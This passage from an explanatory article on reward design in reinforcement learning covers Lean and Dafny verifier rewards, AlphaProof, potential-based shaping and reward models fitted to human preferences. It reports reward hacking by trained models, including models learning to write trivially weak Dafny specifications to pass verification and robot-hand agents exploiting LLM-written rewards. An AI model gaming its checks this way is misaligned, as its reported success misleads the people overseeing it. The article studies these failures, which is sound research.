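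If Lean rejects all eight proofs or accepts all eight, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the verdicts. A single success out of eight has an advantage of 2.65, so rare successes have the most influence. The choice of problems is therefore important. ByteDance trained the Lean prover described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) with a related algorithm, and removed problems that the starting model had solved more than three times or could not solve with any type of prompt.

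### Proofs, tests and matching answers

Training of this kind is often called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term also covers rewards for passing unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, and for giving a final answer that matches a stored one. The language model DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to reason largely from these informal checks. The training step can be the same in every case, but what a pass establishes depends on the check.

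| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the intended theorem |
| Dafny verifies a program | The program meets its contract on every allowed input | Whether the contract is the intended one |
| A program passes unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
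| The final answer matches | The answer equals the stored answer | Whether the reasoning is valid |

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the only test is that [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5. A program that returns the last number passes. Dafny would reject it if the postcondition required the result to be in the list and at least as large as every other element. Answer matching has a similar weakness. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a method that fails on almost every other fraction.

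The informal checks are popular because they need much less preparation. Tests work on ordinary code, and answer matching works on ordinary mathematical writing, whereas a formal check needs someone to state the problem in Lean or write a contract in Dafny.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented case of training on a proof checker's verdicts at large scale. Hubert and colleagues built it around a 3-billion-parameter network that reads the current goal in Lean, proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search tries the proposals and concentrates on the branches that look most promising.

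The agent receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so it looks for short proofs. When a goal splits into several parts, the return is that of the longest branch. If one part takes 3 tactics and the other takes 7, the return from that point is −7. Two parts of 5 tactics each give a return of −5, although the total is still 10, so the agent learns to divide problems evenly. In the coffee task, a preference for speed could favour a route that often failed. Here it affects only which valid proof the search finds, because the training data include only proofs that Lean has accepted.

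AlphaProof uses Lean to filter out failed attempts, then trains its network to reproduce the tactics from the successful ones. It does not compare attempts within a group as GRPO does. Before this stage, the network learned from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in proofs written by people.

Far too few problems existed in Lean for this, so a language model translated about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each. Experts judged only 60% of the translations correct on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The errors mattered surprisingly little for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, and AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

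The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips). By the end, the agent solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. This is good evidence that training on Lean's proof checks made the network better at choosing which steps to try, as well as at sustaining a long search.

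For hard problems, AlphaProof can also train on the problem itself. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and the system practises on them before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues report these results on problems held out from training:

| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems, excluding geometry | Putnam test problems |
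|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3% of the same problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates in North America.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each took two or three days, much longer than contestants have. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and it had solved only 20.3% of past IMO combinatorics problems.

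### Provers since AlphaProof

In its paper on Seed-Prover 1.5, ByteDance concedes that formal proof looked uncompetitive in 2025. Language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language had reached near-perfect scores on the 2024 Putnam, while AlphaProof used about 500 TPU-days per problem to score 56%. Seed-Prover 1.5 narrowed the gap. It proves one lemma (an intermediate result) at a time, stores each one that Lean accepts, and can search Lean's mathematical library or run Python. The reward is 1 for a completed proof and −1 otherwise.

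During training, the prover went from solving about 50% of its practice problems to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. Its accuracy also rose on a separate set of 200 Putnam problems, so it was not just memorising the practice set. The trained prover alone solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems, compared with 331 for the company's previous system in its medium setting.

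Reaching the headline 88% took two more models, one that writes a proof in ordinary language and one that breaks it into lemmas. Lean can check that the lemmas together imply the theorem, but not whether they make the problem easier. ByteDance therefore used language models to reject false lemmas and score each breakdown, so even in mathematics, part of the reward came from models that can be wrong.

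The full system proved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam within nine hours. AxiomProver proved all 12, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). In August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reported proofs of all 672 problems in the current Putnam benchmark, at an average of about $74 each. These are the companies' own figures. Anyone can recheck a published Lean proof, but outsiders must rely on the company for the cost and the amount of human help.

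The newer results are also weaker evidence about training than AlphaProof's. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system built on Claude Code, a general coding agent, with tools for running Lean and searching for theorems. The system also solved all 12 problems, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). It uses Lean to find mistakes while it works on a problem, which helps whether or not the underlying model was trained with rewards from Lean.

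### When the model writes the specification

AlphaProof could train on mistranslated problems, but proving a mistranslated problem doesn't solve the original. Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand. ByteDance found serious errors in one published benchmark and removed mistranslated problems from another set. Provers can help find such errors. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that AlphaProof's successor was good at catching flawed formal statements in the literature. For research-level problems, even the definitions may be missing from Lean's library. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system called Theo that tests proposed definitions by trying to prove further lemmas with them.

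The shortage is larger in software, because most programs have no formal specification. *Re:Form* cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. It therefore trained models to write specifications for existing code. The models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, first learned Dafny's syntax from 3,000 examples. They were then trained with GRPO on 4,500 more, with rewards for code that compiled and for specifications that Dafny could verify against the code.

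Under the second reward, the models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove, which led to the trivially weak specifications described earlier. The extreme case is the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies. As training went on, more of the models' specifications passed, but fewer were as strong as the reference specifications, which another language model, Claude, had written. This is specification hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the output satisfies a formal specification that is too weak or gives the answer away.

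*Re:Form* added a reward for logical strength. To earn it, a specification must accept every input that the reference accepts, and its postcondition must imply the reference's postcondition on those inputs. Dafny checks both conditions. The postcondition "true" does not earn this reward unless the reference's postcondition is also trivial. The added reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the share of specifications that passed verification.

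Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of verified outputs from 8.3% to 14.0% on 300 unfamiliar programs made by combining several functions. The share at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%. The training run took about 36 hours on 64 GPUs.

The model also gains no strength reward for improving a specification that is already provably as strong as the reference. Huang and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing comparison with a graded one. For each program, a language model suggests inputs, the program runs on them, and the language model proposes wrong outputs. A good specification should reject these false input-output pairs, which Huang and colleagues call spectests.

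Their example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Three spectests pair [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong results 14, 100 and 3, and a fourth pairs the empty list with 99. A specification that covers only non-empty lists, and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, rejects just the 3. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects 14 and 100 too. To reject the 99, it must also define the result for an empty list.

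An output earns 0.05 if it contains Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more depending on the fraction of spectests rejected. The weaker specification above therefore earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. If all eight samples in a group pass verification, a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from, but this reward still scores precise specifications higher than vague ones.

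Under this scheme, an empty specification such as "True" would still earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give trivial specifications a total reward of zero. They do the same for outputs that alter the program or tell Dafny to assume a claim without proof.

They compared the method with a version of *Re:Form*'s reward, starting from the same models. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 232 unfamiliar programs, averaged over single attempts:

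| | Before reinforcement learning | *Re:Form*-style reward | Spectest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectests rejected | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% |
| At least as strong as the reference | 2.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% |

The first row favours the spectest reward because it measures what that reward was designed to increase. The second row is a fairer test because the *Re:Form*-style reward targeted that measure directly and still did worse. The share of programs for which at least one of eight attempts verified also rose, from 11.2% before reinforcement learning to 16.8% after it. Huang and colleagues correctly describe this as a 50% gain, but the figure is easy to misread because all eight attempts still failed for more than four in five programs.

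An experiment with a smaller model showed that the verifier was still needed. Without the reward for verification, the model rejected more spectests than under any other scheme, but fewer of its specifications passed Dafny than before reinforcement learning. It had learned to make strong claims about the program that Dafny could not prove. Building the spectests cost about $250, and training all four model sizes took about 3,160 GPU-hours. Scoring the outputs took nearly half the time in each training step, mostly because Dafny is slow.

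Both methods measure how closely a specification describes the existing code, which may have bugs. Suppose a program meant to return the largest number in a list returns the last one instead. The specification "the result is the last element" passes verification in Dafny and rejects every spectest, because the spectests come from running the faulty program. The specification the programmer wanted fails verification and loses most of the reward.

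That failure is useful to a person looking for bugs. *Re:Form* tested its trained model on six translated examples of common Python bugs, and Dafny rejected the code in three of them because it could not prove the intended conditions. To make this systematic, *Re:Form* proposes writing one specification from the user's request and another from the code, then checking that they are equivalent. The specification from the request would still have to capture what the user meant.

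## The case for hand-designed rewards and reward shaping

Software can check a proof or a program because it has an exact meaning, which a robot hand turning a pen lacks. Engineers who train robots and game characters therefore usually write the reward themselves, as a short program, and change it until the behaviour looks right. Most researchers avoid this work by using benchmarks that come with a reward. But Roy (2024) writes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in real applications, how the designer specifies the reward is a major factor in whether a project succeeds.

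A hand-designed reward can make a task learnable when a reward for success alone cannot. Suppose the coffee robot moves at random in four directions, and only one sequence of 20 moves ends in a delivery. The robot will deliver the coffee within 20 moves about once in a trillion (4^20) attempts, and every other attempt will earn a reward of 0. A dense reward, which is nonzero at most steps, lets the robot learn from the failed attempts too.

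*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has yet to pass peer review, describes the trade-off. A reward for completion may be the most faithful to the task, but it often makes exploration too difficult. Designers therefore add terms for distance, speed, orientation, avoiding collisions or finishing a stage. The total is usually a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

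Engineers use these terms to encode what they know about a task. Someone who has built grippers knows that the hand must reach an object before it can grasp it, and can add a reward for reaching. The racing experiment by Mallozzi and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that such knowledge helps, since the better reward also contained more knowledge about driving.

A hand-written reward is also easy to revise after each training run. In a walkthrough from Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, a small wheeled robot learns to drive in a commanded direction. One version of the reward adds forward speed to a score for facing the right way, so the robot can collect one without the other. The next version multiplies them, so driving forward earns reward only if the robot is at least partly aligned with the command. But the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a robot that faces directly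 away from the command and reverses earns as much as one that faces it and drives forward. Anyone watching the robot would notice this quickly and could revise the reward again.

### The base reward and its shaping

*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reward engineering, which creates the reward function (for example, +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step), from shaping, which then adds feedback to speed up learning. It defines shaping as a change that preserves the optimal policy, but this is only true if the designer chooses the added terms carefully.

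In the coffee task, the reward of 1 for delivery is part of the base reward. A penalty for the wet floor would be too, because the designer wants the robot to avoid it. A bonus for moving closer to the office is shaping. To tell them apart, a designer can ask whether a term should still count once the robot knows the best route. A penalty for using energy should still count if battery life matters, but not if its only purpose was to discourage wild movements early in training. Many hand-written rewards add both kinds of term together, which makes it hard to see whether the shaping terms have changed the task.

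### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward while getting closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest of each circle.

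Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a short row of positions and a goal worth 100 at one end. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and each step toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps repeating these two steps eventually collects more than 100. Raising the reward for the goal doesn't help, because the agent can always repeat the two steps more times.

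### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For each step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the base reward plus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is higher nearer the goal, a step towards the goal earns a bonus and a step back takes most or all of it away. The theorem is that adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal.

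The proof needs only the definition of the return. Let s₀ be the state in which the run starts and sₙ the state after step n. The shaping reward on step n has weight γ^(n−1), so the first three steps add

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, like the sections of a folding telescope. After N steps, only two terms remain:

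γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these terms shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded. Shaping then changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return from that state changes by the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping also keeps the ranking of all the other policies the same. Klassen points out that it therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. This is useful because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

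Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some base reward, adding F makes the agent prefer a policy that is not optimal for the base reward. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that this necessity result depends on being free to choose the transition probabilities.

So a bonus of another form may do no harm in a particular task. In the coffee task with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 for each step closer, with no penalty for steps away, makes pacing back and forth forever worth 0.50. Delivery by the dry route is worth 1.01, so the robot still delivers the coffee. But if the base reward for delivery were 0.1 instead of 1, delivery would be worth only 0.26, and the robot would pace instead. A designer who knows the task well may find a safe bonus by calculation or luck, but a bonus based on a potential is safe even if the designer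 doesn't know the transition probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

### A coffee robot that paces

Now let the bonus be 1 for each step closer, again with γ = 0.99 and no penalty for steps away. If the robot paces at the start, it earns 1 on every other step:

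1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50

The dry route earns 20 bonuses, worth 18.2 after discounting, and 0.83 for the delivery, for a total of about 19. The best policy under this reward is to carry the coffee to within one step of the office and pace there forever, which is worth about 58.

For a potential-based version, let Φ be minus the number of steps left on the dry route. Then Φ is −20 at the start and 0 after delivery, and shaping adds 20 to the return of every policy in this table:

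| Policy | Base reward only | Bonus of 1 per step closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver by the dry route | 0.83 | 19.0 | 20.83 |
| Pace at the start | 0 | 50.3 | 20 |
| Pace outside the office | 0 | 58.5 | 20 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A robot standing still earns a shaping reward of γ × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 at every step, which adds up to 20 after discounting over an endless run. The robot on the dry route receives the same total shaping reward within 20 steps. Delivering is therefore still better by 0.83, the value of the delivery reward itself, as it was before shaping.

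The individual rewards still guide the robot well. At the start, a step towards the office earns 1.19 and standing still earns 0.2. From the next square, a step back earns −0.8. The robot can therefore learn from a single step which way to go.

### What happens when a run ends

When a run stops after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) is zero only if the final state has a potential of 0. Otherwise, the term acts as an extra reward, which may differ from one ending to another.

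Suppose the designer measures progress instead, with Φ equal to 20 minus the steps left. The start now has a potential of 0 and the office has 20. A robot that slips on a wet square next to the office ends the run with a potential of 19, so it keeps nearly all the credit for its progress. The short route, with its 0.3 risk of failure, is then worth 18.8 and the dry route 17.2, although the dry route was worth more under the base reward (0.83 against 0.65). Setting Φ to 0 at both endings makes the dry route the better one again.

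The same rule fixes the chess rewards from Abel and Herrmann's lecture. Without discounting, a designer could set Φ to the total value of the pieces captured so far, and to 0 when the game ends. A player who takes eight pawns, two bishops and a queen gains 1.7 during the game and loses 1.7 on the last move, so a win is still worth 1 in total.

The formal theorem needs this condition only for γ = 1. For γ below 1, the theorem assumes that a finished run stays in its final state forever, where shaping adds (γ − 1)Φ at each step. Together, these added terms exactly cancel the leftover term. Training software usually stops at the final state and leaves them out, so the designer has to set the potential to 0 there.

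Shaping can make a reward fail a step-by-step check. For example, if Φ is minus the number of steps left to the office, and 0 at every ending, a robot that slips on the wet floor from a square 2 steps from the office receives +2 for that step. This violates the first section's requirement that no step onto the wet floor earns a positive reward. The optimal policies are still the same as before, because the robot had already given up that amount earlier in the run.

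### What the theorem leaves open

Shaping cannot correct a bad base reward. With γ = 0.95, the coffee reward favours the short route. Any potential that follows the rule about endings adds the same amount to both routes' returns, so the robot still takes the short one.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Suppose the designer makes a sign error and sets Φ to the number of steps left instead of its negative. The first step towards the office now gives a reward of −1.19, and the step back gives 0.8. The optimal policies haven't changed, but the robot first learns to move away from the office and needs much more experience to overcome this.

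In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that a Q-learner that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives only the base reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every value in its table, provided both have the same experience. Under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, their behaviour is also indistinguishable. The choice of potential matters so much because the potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent has to unlearn if the guess is bad.

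The ideal guess is the optimal value function, which gives the best expected return from each state. On the dry route with k steps left, this is γ^(k−1). With this function as the potential, every correct step, including the delivery, earns 0 in total, and every step back earns a negative reward. The agent would need to look only one step ahead, but a designer who knew this function would already know how to do the task.

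Designers use rough estimates instead. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on a square grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that a typical move would make 0.8 steps of progress, so they set the potential to minus the grid distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that value. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the state recorded how many it had, which is similar to adding a reward machine's state to the agent's location. The potential rose with each flag and was calculated using only the number collected and an estimate of how long the whole trip should take. In other tasks, designers can derive a potential from a formal requirement.

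### Rewards written by language models

The 1999 theorem shows how to add a hint safely, but not which hint to add. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to supply this knowledge. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* traces the development from systems in which users described the behaviour they wanted and a language model scored the agent directly. This worked for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as fairness in a negotiation, but the model might have to be run throughout training. In a system called Language to Rewards, the language model could only set the parameters of terms that people had already defined. Later systems let the model write the whole reward as code.

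Eureka, the 2023 system mentioned in the first section, is the best known of these. Its language model writes a batch of reward functions from a description of the task and the simulator's source code. Eureka ranks the rewards by how well the policies trained on them do the task. It keeps the best one and gives the model a summary of how each of that reward's terms changed during training. The model then writes a new batch. This automates the engineer's routine of watching a run and adjusting the reward.

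*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of this process for a robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and all ran without errors. After a million training steps each, the policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted how often such rewards fail. Across 20 tasks with simulated robot hands, 21.2% of the rewards that Eureka generated gave no useful learning signal, and both reward and success stayed near zero. With another 10.4%, the agent earned high reward while failing the task. The figures for URDP, a later system with a more efficient search, were 12.6% and 4.7%.

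In one of their examples, the hands must open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the agent held them slightly open to keep collecting it. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this exploit. If Φ were the size of the opening, the agent would get a bonus for opening the scissors further and a small penalty at each step for holding them still.

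Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so others should repeat the count before anyone relies on the exact figures. The percentages also describe the rewards Eureka generated, not the ones it finally chose. Eureka would normally discard a reward whose policy fails the task, if its measure of success is correct. The immediate effect of a bad candidate is wasted training, and each round of revision in these experiments took about an hour on eight GPUs.

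Their own method is meant to avoid those rounds. It uses data from earlier training runs to estimate which terms in a reward affect success, then tells the language model which ones to leave out. On six new tasks, its rewards led to an average success rate of 85% with no revision. When the language model guessed which terms mattered without the data, the average fell to 9%. This is good evidence for one part of the practitioners' argument, that domain knowledge helps a great deal but has to come from experience with the machine, since a plausible guess may be badly wrong.

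### How much revision helps

*A Bird's-Eye View* uses "iterative reward design" to mean the loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating it and revising the reward. It compared six published methods on simulated robots, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Most methods trained 40 policies per task, in five rounds of eight. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best overall. The differences between the other methods were mostly too small to rank them.

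The benchmark also tested 30 design choices by switching them on one at a time. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of the search
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, even if it was not the last version

The remaining choices, including many of the researchers' own ideas, had small or uncertain effects. A modest search through combinations of simple choices produced two new methods that ranked above all six published ones.

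One experiment tested whether revising a reward after each run improves it. Eureka wrote 16 rewards per task, and the number per round varied, from all 16 at once with no feedback to a single reward revised 15 times. On seven of ten tasks, the number per round made little difference. On three of the harder ones, writing all 16 at once gave the worst result, so feedback helped. When Eureka wrote 80 rewards per task, one round of 80 did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Revision seems most useful when a task is hard and only a few rewards can be tried.

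Revision also tended to change the weights in a reward more than its structure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance from each round's best reward to the benchmark's human-written one, using a metric that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance clearly fell in only one and rose in ten. Closeness to the human-written reward did not predict success, so several quite different rewards can evidently train a good policy for the same task.

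For some tasks, the human-written reward was a poor target. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated how natural the behaviour looked. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

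This was a small study, and two raters cannot represent everyone's idea of natural movement. But the researchers also programmed two humanoid policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the high-scoring trained policies. The problem came from the benchmark's human-written reward, not the language model, because that reward scored hopping and rocking as if they were walking or crawling.

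## The case for learning rewards from human feedback

People can often tell good behaviour from bad without being able to define it, as the two researchers who rated the humanoid videos did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the main reason to learn a reward instead of writing one. Its examples are a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A hand-written reward would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough substitute can lead to reward hacking. A person can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but not if the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. Even then, a person can watch two attempts and choose the better one.

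In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this into a research programme. They assume that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, which would let people train agents to do things they can't do themselves. They admit that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer can take as much work as finding it. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes the answer easier to check.

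Proponents also see an advantage in learning the reward separately from the policy. The user judges only the outcome, and the learning algorithm identifies which actions led to it. If the agent misbehaves, engineers can check whether the reward model scored the behaviour wrongly or the policy failed to earn the reward. They can also use the same reward model to train a better agent later.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

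Nobody can score everything an agent does over thousands of hours of training, so the reward model has to generalise from a small number of judgements. In the 2017 method, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward. Software selects pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model keeps training on all the answers so far.

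To learn from these answers, the reward model needs a formula that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards over two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

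Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Let μ be 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ if they called the clips equal. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −Σ [μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A)],

summed over all comparisons. A choice that the reward model predicted with confidence adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident mistake adds a lot. For language models, raters usually compare two whole answers to the same prompt. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write the loss for each pair as log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is the same formula without ties.

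The last step is to train the policy on the predicted reward. Developers of language models commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training includes the penalty because a reward model's scores become less reliable for answers unlike those it learned from. The 2017 method did not use this penalty and instead collected new comparisons throughout training.

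### The coffee robot's raters

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of runs by the coffee robot, one on each route, and prefer the dry route in 80 of them. Let d be the reward for the dry route minus the reward for the short one, and P the predicted probability that a rater prefers the dry route. The loss is

−80 log P − 20 log(1 − P),

which is lowest at P = 0.8. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives exp(d) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so d = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The loss is 69.3 at d = 0, 50.0 at d = 1.39 and 64.9 at d = 3, where the model is too confident and pays for the 20 raters who chose the short route.

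The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the data can't determine their absolute level. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 101.39 and 100. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy.

The formula also treats consistency as strength of preference. If all 100 raters chose the dry route, the loss would keep falling as d grew, even if each thought the route only slightly better. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. The predicted share of votes for the dry route is then 0.05 + 0.9P, and the same 80 votes give d = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 instead of 1.39.

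The size of d matters because of the penalty in the last step. Suppose the robot's starting policy takes each route half the time. The best policy under the penalty then takes the dry route with odds of exp(d/β) to 1. With d = 1.39 and β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same split as among the raters, while the same d with β = 0.1 gives odds of about a million to one.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

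Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it to measure the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer. They spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task. In separate runs, a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The runs with these "synthetic" labels show how well the method works when the rater makes no mistakes.

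| Task | Comparisons | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 | Nearly as good |
| Eight robot tasks | 1,400 synthetic | Slightly better |
| BeamRider and Pong | 3,300 synthetic | As good or close |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Synthetic | Clear progress, but never as good |
| Enduro | 5,500 human | Better |
| Qbert | 5,500 human | Never got past the first level |

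Surprisingly, a learned reward could train an agent better than the true one. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped because, like a good potential function, it gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. On the Ant task, with a four-legged robot, human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because the researchers had asked raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less.

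In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score at first. Human raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, which amounted to reward shaping. However, a different learning algorithm did about as well using only the score, so the human labels may mainly have made up for a weakness in the original algorithm. The results from human feedback in both domains also come from single runs, while the others are averages over three or five.

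The more important test was on behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged success from videos, so the results show that the method can teach these behaviours, but not how reliably it does so.

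Other experiments tested parts of the method. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from early play and captured only part of the goal. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much.

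### From human raters to AI judges

Reward models for language models now come in two main forms. A scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, and is usually trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes one that takes two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

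For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative judge with GRPO, the algorithm also used to train models on verifier rewards. The training data combined human preferences with synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA chose this design because several recent papers had found that generative judges generalize better to unfamiliar answers than Bradley-Terry models do.

Developers use these judges mainly where no automatic check exists. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first on verifiable rewards, then on software engineering, and then on human feedback, with this last stage meant to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. NVIDIA was still collecting new preference data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where the judge compares every answer with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4.

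In other projects, the human judgements are several steps removed from the reward. The dataset behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million passed curation. People judged some pairs carefully, and language models followed their guidance to label many more. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used one of the resulting reward models off the shelf and collected no human labels of its own. It took its prompts from a well-known dataset of human preferences but did not train on the preferences.

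The chain from human feedback to policy is even longer in a creative writing experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*). They trained a large judge on votes for Reddit stories, used it to label pairs of stories for training smaller judges, and then trained policies with the smaller judges. The large judge agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it had not seen. AI labels make such datasets affordable, but a bias in the first judge can pass to every later model in the chain.

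### How accurate reward models are

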